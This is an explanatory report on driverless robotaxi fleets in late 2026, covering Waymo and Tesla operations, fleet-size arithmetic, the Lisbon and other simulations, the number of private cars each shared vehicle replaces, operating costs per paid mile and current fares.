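# Driverless fleets and private car ownership: how many vehicles a city needs, what they cost, and who should own them

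## What driverless fleets are and where they stand in late 2026

A driverless fleet is a group of self-driving cars that carry many different people each day. Companies in the United States and China already run such fleets as taxi services. City planners are interested in them largely because a private car is driven so little and takes up a parking space the rest of the time. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body attached to the OECD, put the use of a private car in 2015 at about 50 minutes and 30 km a day, or 3.5% of the day.

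Transport researchers call the share of time a vehicle spends serving trips its utilisation. A private car's utilisation is low mostly because the car needs a driver. After the morning commute, the car and its driver are both at the office, so someone across town who wants a car at ten o'clock can't use that one unless a third person brings it over. A driverless car can go to that passenger and then to others, and nobody has to pay a driver while it waits or travels to a pickup.

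One shared car can do the work of fewer than 29 private ones, the number obtained by dividing 24 hours by the 50 minutes a private car is driven each day. People tend to travel at the same hours, and the shared car needs charging and cleaning and has to drive some distance empty between passengers. The actual number has to be calculated and differs from city to city.

### Robotaxis and the services that resemble them

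A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers on request without a human driver. For the passenger, it works much like ride-hailing, in which customers use an app such as Uber or Lyft to book a car with a human driver. In car-sharing, customers instead rent a car for a short time and drive it themselves, usually after walking to where the last customer left it.

In a pooled ride, passengers who booked separately share the vehicle at the same time. A shared fleet means only that many people use the same vehicles in turn. A robotaxi that takes one person to work and then another to the dentist belongs to a shared fleet, but neither ride is pooled. The difference matters a good deal for traffic because only pooling puts more people in each moving car.

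A privately owned driverless car would serve one household and might drive itself home after dropping its owner at work. Tesla's customers do not have one yet, because the company's driver-assistance software still requires the owner to supervise. Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and then only to owners who add their vehicles to its robotaxi fleet (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

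All of these cars drive without anyone at the wheel only within a defined area, on roads and in conditions that the operator has prepared them for and the regulator allows. If a trip would leave that area, the operator declines it or sends the car another way.

Driverless fleets still need a fair number of people to support them. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, or about four times per hundred rides, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects to the word "autonomous" for this reason and prefers "highly automated". The cost of running a fleet includes these staff, along with the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.

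### Who could own the vehicles

Nothing in the technology settles who owns the car. There are at least five candidates:

- **Household:** a family buys a driverless car for its own use, and perhaps rents it out when idle.
- **Technology company:** the firm that develops the driving software also owns the cars and sells the rides.
- **Investor leasing to an operator:** a fund or leasing company buys the vehicles and rents them to whoever runs the service.
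- **Public operator:** a city, region or state owns the transport service.
- **Drivers' cooperative:** drivers own the fleet jointly and divide what it earns.

Real arrangements mix these. In Austin and Atlanta, riders book Waymo's cars through Uber, so one company supplies the driving and another manages the customer relationship. Tesla's plan for 2027 would put household-owned cars into a company-run service. Who owns the vehicles, who controls the software and who sets the fare are therefore separate questions. A city, for example, could own every car in a fleet and still depend on a single supplier for the driving software.

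### Services in December 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator in the United States. In mid-November, Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company provides more than half a million rides a week by its own count. The best recent figure for its fleet comes from two safety recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently every driverless car the company has, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

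Together the two numbers give about 16 rides per vehicle per day, a rough average because some of the recalled cars were probably not carrying the public. Rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter. If rides elsewhere are about as long, each car carries passengers about 110 km a day, compared with the 30 km a day that a private car covers in the International Transport Forum's study. The basic idea of the shared fleet therefore works in practice, but the multiple is three or four, far below 29. The 110 km excludes empty miles, which made up nearly half of Waymo's driving in California that quarter.

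Counts of Waymo's territory differ slightly. After the company opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, gave a total of 14 cities, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave the company's own figure in November as 13 operating areas. Either total makes the service sound more evenly spread than it is. Waymo says little about where its cars are, but Bloomberg assembled estimates, which Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, passed on at the start of September. These are the areas with about a hundred vehicles or more:

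| Area | Waymo vehicles | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin (through Uber) | over 300 | over 390 |
| Atlanta (through Uber) | over 200 | over 260 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |

About half the fleet was in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Rides were even more concentrated. Waymo completed about 357,000 a week in California in September, up to seven in ten of its national total. Los Angeles had roughly three cars per square kilometre and Phoenix about 0.5, so a rider's experience in one city is a poor guide to the service in another.

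Growth in California has become uneven. September's rides were 50% above those of September 2025 but, by Hubbard's figures, only about 8% above the previous weekly peak in April, and third-quarter rides were 3% below the second quarter's. Waymo still plans a far larger fleet, with 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report that Stumpf (2026) summarised in October in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The recall at the end of November covered 4,488 cars, so the company would have to add about 3,500 in December to reach the 2026 target, which looks unlikely.

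The recalls followed two freeway incidents in early November. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped freeway rides everywhere it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing. At the end of November it still had no lasting fix and was keeping its cars off all freeways as an interim remedy.

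This was the second such halt of the year. Similar incidents in May led to a pause that lasted until late July, and in July and August Waymo's California rides fell about 9% below their June level. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the pause, though other causes are possible. The episode matters to planners because it shows that a fleet's defined area can shrink overnight. A fleet that stops using freeways becomes a poor substitute for a car on a long commute, even if it still serves short city trips.

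Waymo's safety record is otherwise good by its own figures. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, it counted 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect of comparable human drivers. Reimer cautions that the software and vehicles keep changing, so results from earlier years may not apply to the cars now on the road.

Tesla is growing from a much smaller base. It began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a human supervisor. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that it now has more than 1,300 vehicles, a count from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies on crowd-sourced and public data. Tesla announced the 10 million miles on 2 December without explaining whether they include supervised driving, and the fleet count may also combine supervised and unsupervised cars. Rides with no safety monitor on board are available in seven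 cities, all in Texas and Florida: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and, since 2 November, Fort Worth. The list comes from *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a notice of the Fort Worth opening by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. In Austin and Dallas, some of the cars are Cybercabs, two-door vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla plans to bring them to Miami on 10 December.

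Zoox, an Amazon company, also builds a four-passenger vehicle without a steering wheel. In July it won the first US approval to charge for rides in such a car, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). Most of what it has done since looks like preparation. In September it was giving free rides in San Francisco (TechSpot, *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*) and opened its first airport service, in Las Vegas (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*). By November its cars were driving in Atlanta without public passengers (CBS News, *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come*) and in Santa Monica with its own employees aboard (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*).

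The main Chinese operators are Baidu, whose service is called Apollo Go, and the specialist firms Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. That figure is more than a year old and the industry changes quickly, so it is not directly comparable with Waymo's current half million.

### Riders, car owners and what remains to be tested

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*), and 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. Among those who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. Riding may well reassure people, but the first to try it were presumably less nervous to begin with, and a single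 survey cannot separate the two effects.

About 92% of US households have a car. Waymo and Tesla together run fewer than 6,000 vehicles, so robotaxis have probably not yet changed that figure noticeably. Most predictions about how a large fleet would affect a city are therefore based on simulations, surveys of what people say they would do, and experience with older services such as car-sharing.

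The case for large driverless fleets comes down to three claims, any one of which could be true while the others are false:

- **Fewer cars owned.** Households would give up cars once rides became cheap and quick enough to get. Forecasters often express this as a replacement ratio, the number of private cars that one fleet vehicle is said to make unnecessary.
- **Fewer cars built.** Factories would turn out fewer vehicles. This does not follow automatically from lower ownership, because a taxi that covers several times the distance of a private car each year will probably wear out sooner.
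- **Better social results under public ownership.** Workers, riders and the public purse would do better if a public operator owned the fleet than if a private company did.

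## How to work out the number of vehicles a city needs

The size of a driverless fleet depends mainly on the busiest hour of the day. A car taking someone to work at half past eight can't fetch a second person across town at the same moment, so the fleet needs at least as many cars as there are separate rides under way. One multiplication gives that number:

*vehicles busy = trips per hour × hours each trip occupies a vehicle*

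This is Little's law, a general result from queueing theory. The hours have to include all the time that keeps the car from its next passenger, such as the drive to the pickup and any empty drive afterwards to a better waiting place, which operators call repositioning.

Suppose a city has 100,000 trips in its peak hour, and each trip occupies a car for 23 minutes: 2 driving to the pickup, 2 while people get in and out, 17 with the passenger on the road and 2 repositioning. Then 100,000 × 23/60, or about 38,300 cars, are busy at once. Some of the fleet will always be charging, being cleaned or under repair. If 90% can be in use at the same time, the city needs 38,300 ÷ 0.9, or about 42,600 cars. Many of them will stand idle for most of the day, and the last few thousand may not earn enough to cover their cost.

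The same arithmetic shows which assumptions matter:

| Change to the example | Busy at the peak | Fleet at 90% in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38,300 | 42,600 |
| One peak trip in ten moves to another hour | 34,500 | 38,300 |
| Half the passengers ride in pairs | 31,700 | 35,200 |
| All the passengers ride in pairs | 25,000 | 27,800 |
| Each pickup takes 3 minutes longer | 43,300 | 48,100 |
| 30% of the trips start within one quarter of an hour | 42,400 | 47,200 |

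The fleet needed falls in direct proportion to peak demand. Pooling also reduces it, but a car that collects two people makes extra stops and a detour. In the table, a shared run takes 30 minutes instead of 23, so pairing all riders removes 35% of the cars rather than half.

Longer waits can raise or lower the number of vehicles a city needs. In the last row, requests bunch together, and a fleet that answers each one immediately needs about 4,100 more busy cars than it would if requests came evenly. Letting people wait up to three minutes would spread the requests out enough to make those extra cars unnecessary. But if people wait longer because cars are coming from further away, each car spends the extra minutes driving, and the fleet has to grow.

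### How far away the nearest free car is

A planner can do better than guess at the pickup time. If idle cars stand scattered at random, with D of them per square kilometre, the mean straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest one is

*1 ÷ (2√D) kilometres*

If idle cars are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one is 1/(2√D) kilometres, where D is the number of idle cars per square kilometre. This comes from integrating the chance of finding no car within r kilometres, e^(−πDr²), over all distances. With one idle car per square kilometre, the nearest is 500 m away on average. Halving that to 250 m takes four per square kilometre.

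The distance by road between two points is usually longer than the straight-line distance, so straight-line distances have to be multiplied by a correction factor. *Toward a Systematic Approach to the Design and Evaluation of Automated Mobility-on-Demand* (Spieser, Treleaven and colleagues) uses 1.38 for Singapore, taken from taxi records. *Autonomous vehicle fleet sizes required to serve different levels of demand* (Bösch, Ciari and Axhausen, 2016) uses 1.43 for the Zurich region. With a factor of about 1.4, a car 500 m away in a straight line has to drive about 700 m, which takes about two minutes at 20 km/h.

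If the example city covers 500 km² and 2,100 cars are free at the peak, the nearest one is about 240 m from a passenger and arrives in a minute. If demand runs a little above forecast and only 200 cars stay free, the pickup takes more than three minutes. Each extra minute of pickup time ties up another 1,700 cars, far more than the 200 still free. Service can therefore get much worse very quickly if the fleet has no reserve of idle cars.

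If half of Waymo's cars are idle, the rule and Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet suggest that the nearest idle car today would be about 400 m away in Los Angeles and 950 m away in Phoenix.

A small fleet needs more vehicles per user than a large one, because its cars are spread more thinly and a passenger is less likely to have one nearby. Bösch and colleagues found that a fleet serving 10% of the Zurich region's drivers needed one vehicle for every ten of them, while a fleet serving 1% needed 1.5 for every ten. The difference faded once the fleet served 5 or 6% of demand. Because of this economy of density, results from a pilot scheme will make a large fleet look less efficient than it would be.

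In practice, idle cars collect near workplaces in the morning while the next passengers wait near homes, so the cars are not scattered at random. In *Estimating savings in parking demand using shared vehicles for home-work commuting*, Kondor, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used phone records to locate the homes and workplaces of just over a million Singapore commuters. They treat the lopsided flow between the two as a built-in limit on how much commuters can share cars.

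Spieser and colleagues put a number on it. They compared the map of where trips end with the map of where trips begin, and calculated the least empty driving that would turn one into the other. Mathematicians call this the earth mover's distance, from the picture of shovelling one heap of soil into the shape of another. Their test for a fleet is whether it can cover distance as fast as passengers create it:

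*vehicles > (trips × (distance with a passenger + least empty distance)) ÷ distance one vehicle can cover*

A study of Singapore added up the trips and the distance travelled over a whole day and calculated a minimum of 92,693 vehicles. A fleet of that size would eventually complete the day's trips, but with very long queues after each rush hour, so the study also simulated waiting times. With 200,000 vehicles, a passenger in mid-afternoon waited about 3 minutes from booking to pickup. The longest rush-hour waits were about 30 minutes with 250,000 vehicles and under 15 minutes with 300,000. Decent service at the peak therefore required roughly three times the minimum fleet.

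### The minimum fleet problem

All of this treats trips as averages. If a planner has a list of actual trips, there is an exact answer to the question of how few cars could serve them. Moe Vazifeh, Paolo Santi and colleagues, working with MIT's Senseable City Lab, published a way to compute it for a large city in 2018. Earlier methods resembled the travelling salesman problem, in which one looks for the shortest route through many places, and according to MIT News' *How many taxis does a city need?* they could cope with only a few tens of vehicles. The new method works like this:

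1. List every trip with its start and end, in both place and time. Each trip is a node, a dot in a diagram.
2. Draw a link from one trip to a later one if a single car could finish the first and reach the start of the second in time.
3. Pick links so that each trip has at most one leading in and one leading out. The picked links join the trips into chains, and each chain is one car's working day.
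4. Pick as many links as these conditions allow. With no links every trip needs its own car, and each link saves one, so the most links give the fewest cars.

Planning trips together can require fewer cars than sending the nearest car to each one. Suppose trips A and B both end at 8:20. Trip C starts at 8:30, and either car can reach it, though A's is closer. Trip D starts at 8:35, and only A's car can get there. A dispatcher who always sends the nearest car gives C to A's car and then needs a third car for D. Sending B's car to C and A's car to D covers all four trips with two cars.

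However, the dispatcher has to know at 8:20 that D is coming, so the results depend on how much it knows in advance. The team tested the method on a year of New York taxi records, in which about 13,500 taxis made some 500,000 trips a day. *Enhanced Mobility with Connectivity and Automation* (Zhao and Malikopoulos, 2019) reports that the city could manage with 40% fewer taxis, without delaying anyone, if the whole day's trips were known in advance and there were no more than 15 minutes between one trip and the next. When the dispatcher knew only the requests of the past minute, the reduction fell to 30%, and a little over 90% of passengers got a car within six minutes.

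Both figures reflect only better dispatching of taxis, which are already a shared fleet, and not people giving up private cars. The saving also depends on one dispatcher controlling every car, and several competing firms would need more cars between them. Carlo Ratti, who directs the lab, told MIT News that about 140,000 vehicles could in theory handle all of Manhattan's travel, around half of today's number.

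### The Lisbon simulation

The best-known estimate for a whole city comes from the International Transport Forum's *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015), which found that nine in ten cars could be removed. That result is still cited in discussions of driverless fleets. The report's principal author, Luis Martínez, simulated one weekday in the municipality of Lisbon, which has 565,000 residents in about 85 km² and 1.2 million daily trips inside its boundary.

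Martínez reconstructed the day's trips from a travel survey and required the new system to provide trips with the same origins and destinations at nearly the same times. Fixed rules determined how each person travelled. Anyone going less than a kilometre walked or cycled. People took the metro if both ends of the trip were near a station and they had to change trains no more than once. Everyone else used a shared driverless vehicle, including all the former bus passengers, because the simulation had no buses. Half the runs had no metro either.

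He tried two services:

- **TaxiBot**, a pooled service, put up to eight people in a vehicle. Nobody waited more than five minutes, and no detour could add more than 20% to a passenger's travel time (or ten minutes, if that was less) or 20% to the distance (or 2 km). A ten-minute trip could therefore take 17 minutes at worst.
- **AutoVot** carried one passenger at a time, with the same limit on waiting.

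In a second set of runs, the shared fleet carried only half the motorised trips outside the metro, and private cars carried the other half. The table shows distances and cars on the road relative to today's level, which is set at 100. Today's fleet is 203,000 cars.

| Service | Metro | Vehicles | % of today's cars | Daily distance | Peak distance | Cars moving at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
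| Pooled, all trips | yes | 21,120 | 10 | 106 | 109 | 35 |
| Pooled, all trips | no | 25,917 | 13 | 122 | 125 | 43 |
| Unpooled, all trips | yes | 34,082 | 17 | 144 | 155 | 57 |
| Unpooled, all trips | no | 46,249 | 23 | 189 | 203 | 77 |
| Pooled, half the trips | yes | 158,667 | 78 | 130 | 131 | 91 |
| Pooled, half the trips | no | 207,802 | 102 | 160 | 161 | 118 |
| Unpooled, half the trips | yes | 166,408 | 82 | 151 | 156 | 103 |
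| Unpooled, half the trips | no | 217,162 | 107 | 191 | 197 | 134 |

Two of the peak distances differ from those printed by the International Transport Forum, which gives 136 and 168 for the pooled half-switched runs, although its own kilometre totals work out at 131 and 161. Its summary also understates how much vehicle numbers and distance increase without a metro, an error others may have copied. It gives the increase in vehicles as 18% for the pooled service and 26% for the unpooled one, but those are shares of the larger fleet. Relative to the fleet that works alongside a metro, the increases are 23% and 36%. The corresponding increases in distance are 15% and 31%, not the 13% and 24% given in the summary.

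Pooling cut the fleet by 38% with the metro and 44% without it, a little more than in the worked example above. It had a much larger effect on the distance driven. Total driving was higher than today in every run, partly because cars drove empty to reach their next passengers and partly because cars replaced buses. Former bus passengers accounted for about 30% of the distance in the pooled runs and nearly half in the unpooled ones. On small local streets, peak traffic rose from 17% of capacity to 22% with pooling and a metro, and to 36% with neither.

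The service was good for passengers, with average waits of between three and four minutes in every fully shared run. Bus passengers gained most. People who now drive would have spent 8% longer travelling door to door in the pooled service with a metro, and 2% less in the unpooled service without one. Both figures assume that drivers now spend three minutes looking for a parking space. At most 25,621 shared vehicles were parked at once, compared with 160,000 cars today, so the city could have removed all on-street parking, which takes up almost a fifth of the street area between the kerbs.

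The fleets are too small for a real operator to copy, for several reasons. More than 99% of the vehicles were moving at the peak, which leaves almost none for repairs or cleaning. If only 90% could be in use at once, the fleet would have to grow from 21,120 vehicles to about 23,500. Martínez found that an electric fleet needed only 2% more vehicles, but he assumed a full charge in 30 minutes. The model also used fixed road speeds for each hour. Twice as much driving at the peak would slow traffic, so each trip would occupy a car for longer and, by the basic formula, the unpooled fleet would have to be larger.

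#### How many cars were there to replace?

The ratio of nine in ten depends on the 203,000 as much as on the 21,120, and the 203,000 looks too high. At the study's own ownership rate of 217 cars per 1,000 people, Lisbon's residents have about 123,000 cars. The figure of 203,000 is also the number of parking spaces in the city, with 153,000 on the street and 50,000 off it. The distances driven also suggest that the lower figure is closer. A total of 3.8 million car-kilometres a day works out to 19 km per car for 203,000 cars and 31 km for 123,000, and the International Transport Forum puts a private car's daily use at 30 km.

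The larger number may include cars that commuters bring in from the suburbs, but the simulated fleet carried nobody across the city boundary, so it could not have replaced those cars. The pooled fleet with a metro is 17% of the number of cars residents own, so each shared vehicle replaces about six cars, compared with nearly ten implied by the published figures. The unpooled fleet without a metro is 38%, so each shared vehicle replaces just under three cars, compared with a little over four.

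#### Why the half-switched runs saved so little

With half the trips switched, the city had between 78% and 107% of today's number of vehicles. The International Transport Forum took this as a warning that the transition may not bring the expected reduction soon. One possible explanation is that Martínez switched trips at random rather than by household. Random switching would leave most cars in use, because a car that makes two trips a day would have a one in four chance of losing both, and a car that makes four would have a one in sixteen chance of losing them all.

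In the half-switched runs, the private fleet shrinks in proportion to the share of trips that private cars carry, and the way trips are spread across households does not affect it. Private cars carry 48% of trips today and 46% in the half-switched runs without a metro. Multiplying today's fleet of 203,000 by 46/48 gives 194,542 cars, and the table behind the study lists 194,537 in one run and 194,275 in the other. With a metro the share is 35%, which gives 148,021 cars, and the study has 147,767 and 148,050.

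That share stayed high because the runs removed the buses, and in two cases the metro, and put half of those passengers into private cars. By the same scaling, a city that kept its public transport and moved half of today's car trips to a shared fleet would keep about 101,500 private cars and add 7,000 to 12,000 shared ones, for a total of about 55% of today's number. Reaching that figure would require whole households to switch. If trips switched at random and each car made just two a day, about 152,000 private cars would remain in use.

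### Why replacement ratios differ

Published replacement ratios range from under three to more than ten. Four studies besides Lisbon come up again and again.

Lawrence Burns and colleagues at Columbia University found that a shared fleet could serve residents of Ann Arbor, Michigan, almost instantly with 15% of the cars. They scattered the trips at random over the area and left out people who drive more than 70 miles a day. *Demand for shared mobility to replace private mobility* (Meshkani, Djavadian and Farooq, 2021) quotes the result as one shared vehicle for every 6.7 cars. Burns (2012), in *Reinventing the Automobile*, had reported that each car in the area made 3.7 trips a day, averaging 8.2 miles and 16 minutes per trip.

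Fagnant and Kockelman (2014), in *The Travel and Environmental Implications of Shared Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled an imaginary city, a grid ten miles on each side with traffic patterns from a US national survey. The shared driverless fleet served about 3.5% of trips, all between 1 and 15 miles long, and unused vehicles moved every five minutes towards places where requests were likely. In the model, each fleet vehicle replaced about eleven cars.

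The Zurich simulation by Bösch and colleagues used far more realistic trips, with exact addresses and travel times from a traffic model, over an area that included most of Switzerland. It did not reposition empty cars, so each car stayed where its last passenger got out until somebody nearby wanted it. One vehicle could replace up to ten cars if passengers accepted a response within ten minutes, but only four if they wanted it within five. People in the simulation requested a car five minutes before they meant to leave, so a response within five minutes meant they did not have to wait.

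In Singapore, the 300,000 vehicles that keep peak waits under 15 minutes compare with 779,890 passenger cars in 2011, a ratio of 2.6.

| City | Cars replaced per vehicle | Waiting | Trips served | Trips per vehicle per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Arbor | 6.7 | almost none | residents driving under 70 miles a day | about 25 |
| Model US city | about 11 | under 20 seconds on average | 3.5% of trips, none over 15 miles | 31–41 |
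| Zurich region | up to 10 | most within 10 minutes of request | 10% of car trips | 27 |
| Singapore | 2.6 | under 15 minutes at the peak | all trips, by every mode | about 20 |
| Lisbon, unpooled, no metro | 4.4 (2.7 on residents' cars) | 5 minutes at most | all trips over 1 km | about 24 |

The last column, partly calculated by dividing one published number by another, helps explain the ratios. They differ by a factor of four, while the work each vehicle does differs by a factor of two at most. Singapore's vehicles are nearly as busy as Ann Arbor's, but their ratio is low because they also carry everyone who now takes a bus or train, about six million trips a day in all, while the comparison counts only cars. The International Transport Forum's review of earlier work describes the Singapore fleet as covering only private-vehicle trips, which makes sharing look much less effective there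 than it was. Kondor and colleagues contrast Singapore's 38% with the 10 to 15% in studies with randomly generated trips. Real commuting patterns probably account for some of that gap, but Zurich's result suggests that they can't account for most of it, since its trips were realistic too.

Trip length and the choice of trips have the opposite effect in the model US city. According to Fagnant and Kockelman, only about 10% of US household cars are in use at any one time. An unpooled fleet serving all of those cars' trips could therefore replace no more than about ten cars per vehicle, even if it never drove an empty mile. A ratio of eleven is possible only because the fleet doesn't serve all of the trips. A household that sold its car would still need another way to make its 40-mile trips. In a later version for Austin, which Zhao and Malikopoulos summarise, the ratio was 9.3.

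Waiting time affects fleet size much more in some cities than in others. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to ten cut the pooled Lisbon fleet by only 11%, but it cut the Zurich fleet by more than half. This is probably because the two fleets had different shares of idle vehicles at the peak. Lisbon is compact and nearly every vehicle was already moving, so a longer wait could free few of them. In the Zurich run with one vehicle for every ten drivers, 31% of the fleet stood unused even at the busiest moment, too far from the people who wanted a ride. A ten-minute wait brought many more of those cars within reach. Repositioning them would presumably have helped too, but it would have added empty miles.

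Charging can also change the ratio. Chen, Kockelman and Hanna, whose work Bösch and colleagues cite, found that an electric shared vehicle replaced only 3.7 to 6.2 cars. Their region was a hundred miles across, so thin demand may have lowered the figure as much as the batteries did. Even so, the result seems inconsistent with Lisbon's extra 2%, and a planner with an electric fleet should put the actual charging time into the formula. At the other extreme, *Fleet Sizing for Pooled (Automated) Vehicle Fleets* describes a service for Zurich that is closer to a bus network than to a robotaxi service. People with similar trips gather at fixed stops and share vehicles of various sizes. In the best case, the service needs 3.7% of today's fleet, or one vehicle for 27 cars.

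All the ratios in the table are weakened by the assumption that trips stay the same however good or bad the service is. Cheap rides would attract new trips, and long waits would drive people back to their own cars. Meshkani and colleagues let demand and fleet size adjust to each other in a small simulation of downtown Toronto, covering 15 minutes of the morning peak. Pooled driverless cars replaced public transport, and travellers chose how to travel each day based on the previous days. Over seven simulated days, shared trips rose from 670 to 959 and the fleet from 200 to 238, with a dip on the second day when the fleet shrank as demand was growing. Trips by private car fell by 10%. The fleet grew more slowly than its ridership, as expected from economies of density, but 15 minutes in one district is little to base a forecast on.

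Waymo's cars give about 16 rides a day each in 2026, compared with 20 to 27 for most of the simulated unpooled fleets above. Some of the shortfall is no doubt temporary, because the company is still adding cars and territory. Its passengers also pay a fare, which no one in the simulations had to do. A private car in Ann Arbor makes 3.7 trips a day, so 16 rides equal the daily trips of about four private cars. At Waymo's rate, Lisbon without a metro would need about 69,000 vehicles for the trips that the simulation covered with 46,249.

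## What a trip costs and how many vehicles are worth buying

Whether the last few thousand cars needed to meet peak demand are worth having depends on what each one costs to keep, how many hours a year it is needed, and what passengers will pay. The calculation starts with the cost of a paid mile, which is a mile driven with a passenger aboard.

### The cost of a paid mile

An operator pays for every mile its cars drive and earns fares on only some of them, so

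*cost per paid mile = yearly cost of the vehicle ÷ (miles it drives in a year × share of those miles with a passenger)*

By Hubbard's figures, the paid share of Waymo's miles in California fell from 59% in the second quarter of 2026 to 52% in the third. A car that costs $0.70 for each mile it drives would have cost $1.19 per paid mile in the second quarter and $1.34 in the third.

Operators publish little about their running costs, so the breakdowns come from outsiders. One of the more detailed, from the website Live in the Future, combines analysts' estimates with known sensor prices and is a rough guide. It spreads the price of each car over four years, as Bank of America did in a 2025 analysis, and assumes each car drives 120 miles a day. The last three rows below are calculated from the others, using Waymo's 52% for all three cars.

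| Yearly cost per vehicle | Waymo, Jaguar I-PACE | Waymo, Ojai (newer model) | Tesla Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and sensors | $43,750 | $25,000 | $11,250 |
| Insurance | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Cleaning and daily operations | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Maintenance | $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Charging | $1,825 | $1,825 | $1,825 |
| Remote staff | $1,867 | $1,867 | $0 |
| Total | $65,442 | $45,692 | $27,075 |
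| Per mile driven | $1.49 | $1.04 | $0.62 |
| Per paid mile | $2.87 | $2.00 | $1.19 |

The assumed mileage is realistic, since Waymo's cars average about 130 miles a day, of which about 68 are paid. The sum for remote staff is also plausible. Waymo's cars need remote help 4.9 times per thousand miles, or about 215 times a year at this mileage, which leaves nearly $9 each time. It is harder to believe that Tesla would spend nothing on remote staff.

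The car and its sensors are the largest cost in every column, and estimates of their price vary widely. The table implies about $175,000 for the Jaguar and $100,000 for the Ojai. Social Capital, an investment firm, estimates that a typical robotaxi costs about $120,000 and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of nearly $50,000 by 2030. Halving the price of the Ojai would cut the cost of each paid mile by $0.55.

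Other published figures are much lower, including some from the same website. Live in the Future's *A Car With No Steering Wheel Will Start Charging Passengers Monday* gives running costs per mile of $0.69 for Zoox, $0.64 for Waymo and $0.28 for Tesla, plus $0.46 if a Tesla carries a safety monitor. With the costs in the table, an Ojai would have to drive about 195 miles a day to reach $0.64 a mile. A cost per mile is hard to interpret without the yearly mileage and a list of the costs it includes.

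#### Depots, software and the cost of being small

The table leaves out several operator costs. If depot space cost $500 a month per car, it would add $0.26 to each paid mile. Interest at 8% on an Ojai would add about $0.18. Waymo does now borrow, and Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that it closed a $5 billion loan in October.

Other costs are incurred per city or per company rather than per car, so they add less to the cost of each mile as the fleet grows. The consultancy BCG estimates that starting a service in a new US city costs $15 million to $30 million, mostly for software, connectivity and mapping. The midpoint of that range, spread over five years, comes to about $0.66 per paid mile with 300 cars and $0.07 with 3,000.

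Developing the driving software costs far more, but nobody outside Alphabet knows how much. The division that contains Waymo had $372 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, so it spent about $2.4 billion in three months, some of it on other businesses. If Waymo's development cost only $1 billion a year, covering it would take about $10 from each paid mile with the present fleet, $2.20 with 20,000 cars and 13 cents with the 350,000 robotaxis that BCG expects in the United States by 2035.

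These shared costs probably explain why BCG's estimate of the present cost, $5 to $10 per kilometre ($8 to $16 per mile), is several times the totals in the table. BCG expects operators to break even with 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles across 10 to 15 cities. It expects the US cost to fall to about $0.80 per kilometre ($1.29 per mile) by 2035, but it gives the same figure for the eventual fare, which leaves little room for profit.

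Social Capital cites a more optimistic projection of $0.25 a mile by 2035, but insurance, electricity and maintenance alone come to $0.29 per mile driven in the Tesla column, before the cost of the car or cleaning. Kunde (2026), in *Robotaxis*, reports that McKinsey expects a market of up to $430 billion in 2035. To reach that figure, BCG's most optimistic worldwide fleet for that year, about 3 million vehicles, would have to take in $6.30 per paid mile at the table's mileage. The two firms must be assuming very different fleets, mileages or fares.

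Such comparisons still include Bösch and colleagues' 2018 estimate for Switzerland. It is now mainly of historical interest because they had no large driverless fleet to take cost data from, but their warning that cleaning could use up much of a shared fleet's savings remains reasonable.

### What passengers pay now

Waymo calculates a fare from a minimum price, the distance and the length of the trip, and may adjust it for demand. ThePricer, a consumer website, gives Waymo's Las Vegas tariff as $9.49 plus $1.23 a mile and $0.45 a minute. It reports that Tesla charged $3 plus $1.40 a mile in Austin in March 2026. At an average speed of 20 mph, those tariffs work out as follows:

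| Trip | Waymo, Las Vegas | Per mile | Tesla, Austin | Per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | $14.65 | $7.33 | $5.80 | $2.90 |
| 4.25 miles | $20.46 | $4.81 | $8.95 | $2.11 |
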